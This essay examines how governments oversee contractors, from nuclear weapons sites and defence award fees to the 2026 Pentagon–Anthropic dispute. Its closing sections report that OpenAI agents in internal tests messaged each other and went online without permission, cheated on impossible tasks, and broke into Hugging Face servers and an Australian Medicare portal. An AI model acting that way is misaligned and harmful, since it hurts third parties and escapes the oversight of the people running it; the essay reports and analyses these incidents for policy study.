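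In most of these cases, someone other than the government's day-to-day supervisors exposed the problem. Los Alamos in 2004 is a partial exception, because the Department of Energy had been demanding better management there since 2001.

The clearest improvement came at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. But the regulator had been inspecting both sites more closely for years before the takeover, and most of Burghfield's improvement probably came before it too. Sustained inspection may therefore have done more for safety than the change of owner.

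### The problem of studying only failures

The public knows about these cases because something went wrong. If a field office notices a broken camera and gets the operator to repair it, there is no congressional hearing. These cases therefore understate how often ordinary supervision works. They also leave out operators that were just as careless but avoided a scandal by luck.

The same selection can make a government's response look more effective than it was. Suppose a site has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year. In the year after an accident, it has a 95 percent chance of avoiding another, whether the government replaces the operator or does nothing.

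Even a long period without a serious accident is weak evidence that a new operator has made a site safer. At that level of risk, a site has a 66 percent chance of going eight years without a serious accident. If a new operator halved the risk, the chance would rise to only 82 percent.

Governments also tend to use their harshest measures on the operators they already consider weakest, so simply comparing punished and unpunished sites could make punishment look harmful. To find out what a measure achieved, researchers need similar sites or companies that did not face it. The nuclear cases have no such comparison group, but two studies of the electricity industry do for at least some of their results.

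### Cost cuts that a contract does not cover

Economists have a general explanation for why a private operator might neglect safety. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself or pay a contractor, using prisons as the main example.

Contracts are incomplete. A prison contract can require 120 hours of training for new guards, but it cannot describe every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever controls the prison decides what to do in situations the contract does not cover. A private contractor can use this control to cut costs without asking anyone, whereas a public manager needs the government's approval.

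Suppose a manager could drop a safety check that costs $1 million a year and is not mentioned in the contract. Reorganising the work without it would take effort worth $200,000. Dropping it would raise the yearly chance of a $300 million accident from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, which adds $900,000 to the expected harm. The table compares this with dropping a nearly useless check that costs the same.

| | Important check | Nearly useless check |
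|---|---|---|
| Money saved | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Added expected harm | $900,000 | $200,000 |
| Manager's effort | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net effect on society | −$100,000 | +$600,000 |
| Private contractor's gain | +$800,000 | +$800,000 |
| Public manager's gain | −$150,000 | +$200,000 |

A private contractor on a fixed price would drop both checks, because the harm falls on other people. In the model, a public manager has to bargain with the government and receives half of the saving left after subtracting the harm. For the important check, that half is only $50,000, too little to justify the effort, so the manager keeps the check.

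Public managers can also be too passive. If the government could get 60 percent of the benefit by hiring someone else to carry out the idea, the manager's share from dropping the useless check would fall from $400,000 to $160,000. The manager would then leave the check in place, although dropping it would benefit everyone.

In the paper's notation, cost-cutting effort *e* saves *c(e)* and reduces quality by *b(e)*. Society does best if effort stops where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, when the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the harm. A private contractor stops where *c′(e) = 1* and so cuts costs too far. A public manager stops where *(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1* and cuts them too little. λ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the manager is harder to replace.

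The model does not imply that private firms always deliver worse quality, because they have at least as strong an incentive as public managers to find improvements, for which they can negotiate a higher price. Public operation is clearly better only if the harm from cost cuts nearly equals the savings and private firms have little advantage in improving quality. Hart and colleagues thought this probably described maximum-security prisons, but not rubbish collection. They also favoured private suppliers for weapons, because the government can test whether a weapon meets its specifications.

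The evidence from prisons was limited. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three highly and thought differences in reporting might explain some of the gap. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one.

The argument fits some nuclear contracts better than others. Most American operators are reimbursed for their costs and do not keep what they save, so they have less reason to cut checks. The British contracts gave operators a stronger incentive to save. Sellafield Ltd earned fees for savings, and the contract for the Atomic Weapons Establishment counted postponed spending as a saving.

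An operator whose costs are reimbursed loses little when a project goes over budget. GAO has listed the Department of Energy's contract management as a high-risk area since 1990, partly because the department has struggled to produce reliable cost and schedule estimates for cleanup. In July 2026, GAO reported on a newer type of cleanup contract, under which the department and the contractor agree on the work in smaller pieces called task orders. Changes made after the award had added more than $500 million to the cost of the task orders GAO examined. Costs generally grew less where the contractor bore more of the risk.

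The auditors measured costs, not accidents, so their findings don't settle whether every operator should pay for its overruns. A contractor that pays for overruns also saves money by skipping safety checks that its contract doesn't specify. Before shifting more financial risk to operators, the government would need to know which safety work their contracts leave out.

### Rewarding what officials can measure

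Officials can reduce this problem by measuring more of an operator's safety work, but the measurements can distort the operator's priorities. Hart and colleagues cite work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who showed that a strong reward for one objective can lead people to neglect others. If a nuclear operator earns money for meeting production milestones but nothing for questioning a doubtful procedure, it has a reason to concentrate on production, even if its managers also care about safety.

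Acea, an Italian utility that supplies electricity and water in and around Rome, hires outside firms to maintain its power grid. After several fatal accidents, it decided in 2007 to record in detail how well these firms followed its safety and quality rules and to use the results when awarding new contracts. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to design the system, studied its effects in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*.

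The system worked as follows:

1. Acea listed 136 items that an inspector could check, such as the condition of machinery, safety at the worksite and the legal status of workers.
2. It chose worksites at random and sent rotating teams of its own engineers to inspect them.
3. The engineers gave each item they could check a 1 if the firm complied and a 0 if it did not. A typical inspection covered about 34 items.
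4. Acea weighted the items from 2 to 10 and calculated each firm's average over the previous 12 months. It called the result, which ranged from 0 to 1, the firm's reputation index.
5. In later auctions, price would count for 75 percent of a bid's score and the index for 25 percent.

Under this formula, a firm offering a 20 percent discount with an index of 0.9 would score 0.375. A cheaper rival offering 30 percent with an index of 0.5 would score 0.35 and lose. Acea gave new firms the average index of the other bidders, so they did not start at a disadvantage.

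The first inspections took place in October 2007, but Acea did not tell the firms what they were for until 20 December. Until then, the firms complied with about 25 percent of the items inspected. Compliance rose above 80 percent before the first auction under the new rules, in May 2010, and later settled at about 90 percent. Compliance on worksite safety items alone averaged 31 percent before the announcement and 75 percent between the announcement and the first new auction.

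All groups of suppliers improved, from the most successful bidders to those that rarely won. They improved most on the most heavily weighted items, which suggests they were responding to the reward and not only to the inspections. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument would also predict this. But firms did not improve their scores at the expense of the service. Blackouts became rarer and shorter in Acea's area than at comparable utilities, while its water service, which the new system did not cover, showed no similar change.

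The improvement cost Acea very little, since it did not pay significantly more for its contracts compared with other utilities. Andreyanov and colleagues suggest that firms with good scores pushed their rivals to bid more aggressively, so suppliers paid for much of the improvement through lower profits. Suppliers strongly opposed the system, and lawyers disagreed over whether European procurement rules allowed a buyer to score a bidder's past work. A new management team dropped the scoring rule in June 2011, after only 36 auctions.

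Compliance stayed high for years afterwards, but this cannot be credited to the scoring rule alone. Acea kept the inspections and gave its engineers a new power to stop work until a firm proved it was fixing major violations. The inspections, the stop-work power or better habits among the firms may have sustained compliance.

The evidence on accidents is also weaker than the evidence on compliance. The study estimated that safer work was worth €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, but it did not measure a fall in deaths. It assumed that every 200,000 to 300,000 small departures from safe practice lead to one death, a ratio Acea's engineers used. Such a fixed ratio would be even less reliable for rare nuclear accidents. Los Alamos, for example, had an excellent record on everyday injuries in the year its drum burst.

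### Why ratings may not work as well at a nuclear site

The Acea system depended on frequent competition. A firm that ignored a safety rule could lose points within weeks and an auction soon afterwards. Andreyanov and colleagues warn that such a system suits only buyers that hold many auctions for similar contracts.

A nuclear weapons site has one main operator, which may keep its contract for 10 or 20 years. A poor rating can reduce the operator's fee immediately, but the next competition for the contract may be years away and attract only a few bidders.

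Hazards at nuclear facilities are also harder to list than those in electrical work. An electrical engineer can see whether a ladder is sound or a worker has the right equipment. At Los Alamos, reviewers read the procedure that specified organic absorbent and did not recognise the danger. A checklist could have confirmed that workers followed the procedure, but the procedure itself was wrong.

The method might work better among the subcontractors that nuclear operators hire for routine construction and maintenance. An operator that contracts out many similar jobs a year could inspect them at random and give future work to the safer firms. This could reduce electrical accidents and falls, but the government would learn little from it about how the operator itself manages nuclear hazards.

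### Defence award fees

The United States has much more experience of paying contractors for good ratings than of using ratings to choose them. In 2005, GAO examined a random sample of 93 from a group of 597 large defence contracts that offered award or incentive fees. GAO told Congress in 2006 that the Pentagon had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees on the 597 contracts, whether or not the projects met its expectations.

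The auditors found several reasons. Officials often judged contractors on matters that had little to do with whether a project was on time, on budget and capable of what the military needed. They paid much of the fee for merely acceptable work and gave some contractors a second chance to earn money they had missed. The Pentagon had not collected the data needed to test its belief that fees improved performance.

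The Pentagon accepted most of the recommendations in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005). In 2006 it told officials to link fees to results and limited contractors' second chances to earn missed fees. But it rejected the advice to pay award fees only for better-than-satisfactory work. Its 2007 rules still allowed up to half the fee for satisfactory work, the same maximum that later applied to Los Alamos.

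These findings show that officials can keep paying award fees for disappointing results. The NNSA's ratings for fiscal 2025 raise a similar concern, because the agency rated most sites Excellent although its large construction projects were billions of dollars over budget. The auditors did not compare similar contracts with and without award fees, so their findings do not prove that the fees have no effect. A project that went badly might have gone worse without a fee at stake.

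### The panel that wanted to abolish award fees

Some advisers concluded that award fees were making the nuclear weapons sites worse. Congress set up a panel to examine the NNSA's management problems, according to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Norman Augustine, a former company chairman, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, co-chaired the panel, which reported in 2014, after the Y-12 break-in and the burst drum.

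Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told Congress that award fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the sites' main work, and that an adversarial relationship had sometimes replaced the trust between operators and officials. The panel wanted the government to pay a fixed fee that reflected the operator's investment and risks, and to reward good work mainly with a longer contract. It also wanted fewer audits and inspections, and smaller or reorganised field offices.

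The NNSA's own 2022 review also criticised award fees, finding that they often led an operator's senior managers and corporate board to focus on scoring well in the yearly evaluation (Leone, 2022, *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*). One of the few benefits it identified was that the fees attracted more bidders. Industry executives had similarly warned in 2015 that the Department of Energy could lose competition if it stopped offering performance fees (Fletcher, 2015, *Without Fee Incentives, DOE Risks Losing Competition, Industry Execs Say*). They had an obvious interest in higher fees, but a government that wants to replace operators needs companies willing to bid.

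The panel's case for less inspection is harder to reconcile with the accidents. Before the Y-12 break-in, the department had cut back inspections for much the same reasons, and its field office stopped questioning how the operator did its work. Mies would probably answer that the department needed better inspections rather than more of them. The panel also wanted stronger expertise in assessing nuclear risks and clearer responsibility for safety. But that expertise takes years to build, much longer than the few months an agency needs to cut inspections.

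Six years later, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that relations had improved and were no longer "dysfunctional", as the panel had described them. Senior officials and operators trusted each other more and planned more work together. This improvement did not depend on abolishing award fees, since the government had adopted few of the panel's proposals for contracts.

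Staff at the sites still complained about excessive rules. The NNSA had identified 91 burdensome requirements, 33 of them on security and 14 on safety, and promised to review 16 of them in 2019. Scientists often could not tell where requirements came from, and the operator's own managers had imposed some of them. Operators' employees also told the National Academies that they would still take the blame if something went wrong, which gave them a reason to avoid any risk.

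All these reviews relied heavily on interviews. They are good evidence that people found the system frustrating, but they did not test whether fixed fees or fewer inspections changed the number of accidents.

### Competition on price and competition on quality

Competition can make the incomplete-contract problem better or worse. Hart and colleagues argue that if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose between many suppliers, a firm that cuts quality loses business, so it has the right incentives. Neighbours of a plutonium plant cannot choose between operators, so the government has to judge the operator's safety for them.

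Competition can lead to worse results when a government buys mainly on price. Andreyanov and colleagues cite several studies in which stronger price competition led to lower quality, cost overruns or delays. A firm may win because it has underestimated the work or plans to save money in ways the contract does not forbid.

In the 1990s, a private company called ESMOR won the contract for a detention centre in New Jersey. It had bid well below a rival, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. It hired former warehouse guards and gave them too little training. During a riot in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a payphone.

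American nuclear competitions rely less on price. For its newer cleanup contracts, for example, the Department of Energy also considers bidders' key managers, past performance and proposed approach, according to GAO. The research on price competition is therefore a reason for caution about choosing the cheapest operator, but it isn't evidence against all re-tenders.

The department has little evidence of its own on whether re-tendering contracts is worthwhile. Congress required the NNSA to report on the costs and benefits of its competitions, including the one for Pantex and Y-12 that ended with a $22 billion award in January 2013. In 2015, GAO found that these reports needed to be clearer and more complete. For one competition, the NNSA's cost estimate left out an expected $262 million in fees for achieving savings and more than $20 million that the new contractor spent during the handover,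 according to HSToday.

### Nuclear power stations under new owners

The best statistical evidence on nuclear safety after a change of owner comes from commercial power stations. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the buyers sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would cut corners to increase profits.

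*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared safety at the reactors before and after the sales. Safety might have improved everywhere during those years, so Hausman subtracted the change at the reactors that utilities had kept, a method called difference-in-differences. This avoids part of the selection problem in the nuclear weapons cases, because most of the reactors had not recently had a notorious accident.

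She found no sign that safety had worsened, and it may have improved. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, an increase that other research put at 10 percentage points.

Hausman suggests that owners had a strong financial reason to avoid accidents. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is shut down. Under the old system, utilities could recover more of their costs through regulated prices. In the terms of Hart and colleagues' model, the new owners would bear some of the harm from a dangerous cost cut, so they could not ignore all of it.

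Hausman cautions that her data could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner that expects to close a reactor soon may skip repairs. She adds that the incentive depends on a strict regulator that can shut a dangerous plant.

That incentive is much weaker at a nuclear weapons site. When Los Alamos stopped work in 2004, the government paid nearly all of the cost, and the University of California had no daily sales revenue to lose. Hausman's findings therefore suggest that a shutdown disciplines a private operator best when the operator has to pay for it.

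### When a threat to replace the operator is believable

The NNSA can remove some contractors quickly. It had the guard company at Y-12 dismissed about two months after the break-in, because the plant's operator could hire the guards. The operator stayed for another two years.

Replacing an operator usually takes years. The NNSA decided in 2020 to replace the company running Y-12, but that company is still there. Cleanup contract awards for liquid waste at Savannah River and waste tanks at Hanford also collapsed after bid protests, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*.

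This supports the idea that termination is a believable threat mainly when a government can easily replace the contractor. But how easily it can do so depends partly on how it has organised the site. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons site in Britain either, yet the Ministry of Defence took over the Atomic Weapons Establishment within eight months of announcing its decision. The company kept its staff and licences, so the ministry did not need to find another operator.

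Having an alternative operator is not enough if officials are reluctant to act. The immigration service knew of another company that had wanted to run the New Jersey detention centre. It also had evidence that ESMOR had broken the training terms of its contract, but it did not do all it could to enforce them. Months before the riot, one of the service's officers complained about the centre, and ESMOR encouraged the service to reassign that officer.

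Making operators easier to replace can also weaken a site. The National Academies found that when Sandia changed operators in 2017, it lost all its top managers and many of those below them. They also worried that contracts of 5 to 10 years were too short, because laboratories plan some of their research decades ahead. In Hart and colleagues' model, managers who expect the government to replace them have less reason to invest in improvements.

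Governments have other ways to pressure an operator they cannot easily replace. Acea's engineers could stop a single job until the firm fixed the violation, without cancelling its contract or holding a new auction. Nuclear officials can also stop dangerous work, but under most American contracts the government keeps paying the staff while they wait. The government could give operators more reason to prevent stoppages by refusing to pay a fee for the lost time when the operator was at fault.

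## The Pentagon as a customer: its dispute with Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon can drop an AI supplier much faster than the NNSA can replace the operator of a weapons laboratory, because several companies sell similar products. In early 2026 it moved to drop Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for threats to national security. The decision followed a disagreement over what the military could use Claude for, not an accident. Two federal courts have since disagreed on whether the government's response was lawful.

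### What the Pentagon buys from AI developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) describes the aim as developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little human direction. The companies would receive the full amounts only if the Pentagon used all the options in their contracts, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, compared with about $2.5 billion a year for the contract to run Los Alamos.

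American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin described how the Pentagon receives and uses the model in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her account relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut:

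1. Anthropic trains a model and supplies it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model with prompts that resemble its intended uses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. The Pentagon decides whether to put the model into use.
4. After that, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it.
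5. To provide an update, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

This is almost the reverse of a government-owned, contractor-operated site, because a private company owns the product and the government runs it.

| | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Government | Anthropic |
| Who runs it day to day | Private operator | Pentagon and its contractors |
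| What the government pays for | The site's costs, plus a fee | AI services, up to a ceiling |
| Main form of control | Broad rights to intervene in how the operator works | Testing each model and deciding whether to use it |
| Alternatives | Few qualified bidders | Several competing developers |

The Pentagon therefore had a lot of control over its own use of Claude, but much less over how Anthropic developed it. Anthropic also had many other customers, whereas a company that runs a weapons laboratory exists mainly to run it.

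### Two restrictions

Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may do with Claude. The Pentagon's version allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

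The government still trusted Anthropic while these limits were in force. During that time, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Pentagon records contain no supply-chain concern about it from before March 2026.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

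Amodei argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

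The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the law to be the only limit on how the Pentagon used AI. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services. By then the argument was becoming public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations.

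### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses and threatened it with one of two measures if it refused.

The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, and the second that the military could not do without it. Neither involved taking the company into public ownership.

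Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this wider ban.

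Other agencies acted quickly, including two that oversee nuclear facilities. The NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post.

The Pentagon prepared its written justification afterwards. Michael completed a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the official letters on 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei that morning to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

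### One label under two laws

Hegseth used two laws that both refer to "supply chain risk" but define it differently. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
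| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on Anthropic | Exclusion from contracts for national security systems | Removal from Pentagon systems and a ban on contractors using Claude in Pentagon work |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
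| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Before using section 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence.

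Section 4713 also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth decided that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. According to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), a supplier has 60 days after receiving notice to ask the appeals court in Washington to review the decision. Anthropic (2026) told that court it received the Pentagon's formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

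On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in the California case. But on 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in the other case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during an active conflict.

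### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government produced no evidence that this was possible and stopped relying on the claim. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version.

Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tested each version of Claude and decided when to use it. Only the government's lack of "trust" in Anthropic set the company apart. Michael's main evidence for this distrust was Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and its statements to the press. Lin therefore found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Lin also found that the government had violated the company's right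 to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

She found that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on certain contract terms. The Pentagon had also not followed the required procedure. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations gave that job to the intelligence under secretary. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures.

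The government's other dealings with Anthropic also made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential, and Michael had kept negotiating with it after calling it an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

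### The appeals ruling

A month later, the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

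Katsas pointed out that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

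The California record makes incidents of this kind look less alarming. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the military operation, but he did not identify any attempt to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

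According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also accepted that milder measures were not reasonably available and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. The judges doubted that the label had done much additional damage to Anthropic's reputation, since the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion. They found that giving Anthropic a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government needed to act quickly.

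Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces lawful restrictions must give in to the defence secretary or risk being officially designated a security threat.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and agreed that section 3252 required a worse motive. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied on the officials' repeated attacks on Anthropic's public statements and ideology. The appeals judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and concluded that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing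 a contract term.

They also emphasised different technical facts. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon is already using, as Lin found, but it can decide during training what the next model will refuse to do. Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a model may behave differently in a situation that nobody thought to test.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The case was still open that month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of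 its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the surviving designation does not bar other agencies from using it.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. A company that adds its own limits to a weapon or intelligence system makes military policy without answering to voters. Someone also has to interpret those limits, possibly during an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander cannot rely on a tool that may not carry out an order, or wait for a supplier's permission while under attack.

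The America First Policy Institute supports the government's position. In its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason not to buy Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer agreed in the appeals court that a government that did not trust the model could simply stop doing business with the company (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government answered that it had to act quickly. It also argued in California that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, when its model might be inside another company's product. That is a real difficulty, but Michael had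 not mentioned it in his assessment, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules also have ways to exclude subcontractors.

Anthropic's position is that a supplier should be free to refuse a use it considers unsafe and to explain why in public. The customer can then go elsewhere. A company that could also lose its other customers by refusing has much less freedom to negotiate. A model's developer may also know more than the buyer about where the model is unreliable. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A developer that expects punishment for admitting its product's limits has a reason to keep quiet, as did staff at Los Alamos's cleanup contractor when managers pressed them to play down problems.

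The government's argument for control is therefore stronger for removing Claude from military systems than for the rest of its response. Trump's order also applied to agencies that buy office software and have no weapons to control.

### Exclusion as a sanction

A government can quickly exclude a supplier when others can take its place. Hegseth signed the designation a week after his ultimatum, while the NNSA has spent six years trying to replace the operator of Y-12. Even so, the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude because it depended on it, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime.

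The effects are hard to contain. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. Contractors were also unsure what the ban covered. The National Law Review could not say for certain whether a company doing Pentagon work could use accounting software that runs on Claude, and it expected some contractors to stop using Anthropic's products entirely as a precaution.

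Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the threat. Government business was valuable to the company but not essential to its survival. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin's view in March that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", because the Pentagon could have protected its chain of command by ceasing to use Claude.

Excluding a developer after a safety failure could protect the government from a product it considers dangerous, but it would not give officials the right to inspect the developer, stop a risky experiment or require better safeguards. The company could keep building the same models and selling them to everyone else. By contrast, when the NNSA replaces a laboratory's operator, it keeps the laboratory and can set new terms for the next operator.

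## A safety failure without an operating contract: OpenAI's agents in 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which work with little human direction, broke into an Australian government website and then into the systems of another AI company. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI was running them in internal tests that no government owned, paid for or supervised. Officials could therefore ask questions, go to court or write new laws, but they had no field office staff to send in and no contractor's fee to cut.

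### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents looked for ways to cheat.

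About 1,200 agents communicated with each other, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

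Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff took a shared service offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. Two days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

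The leaders who handled the July problem did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. Similarly, nobody at Y-12 had worked out what its many equipment faults meant together.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not yet know that its agents were the attackers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which found the connection a day later.

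### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened first but came to light later. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. The agent retrieved aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

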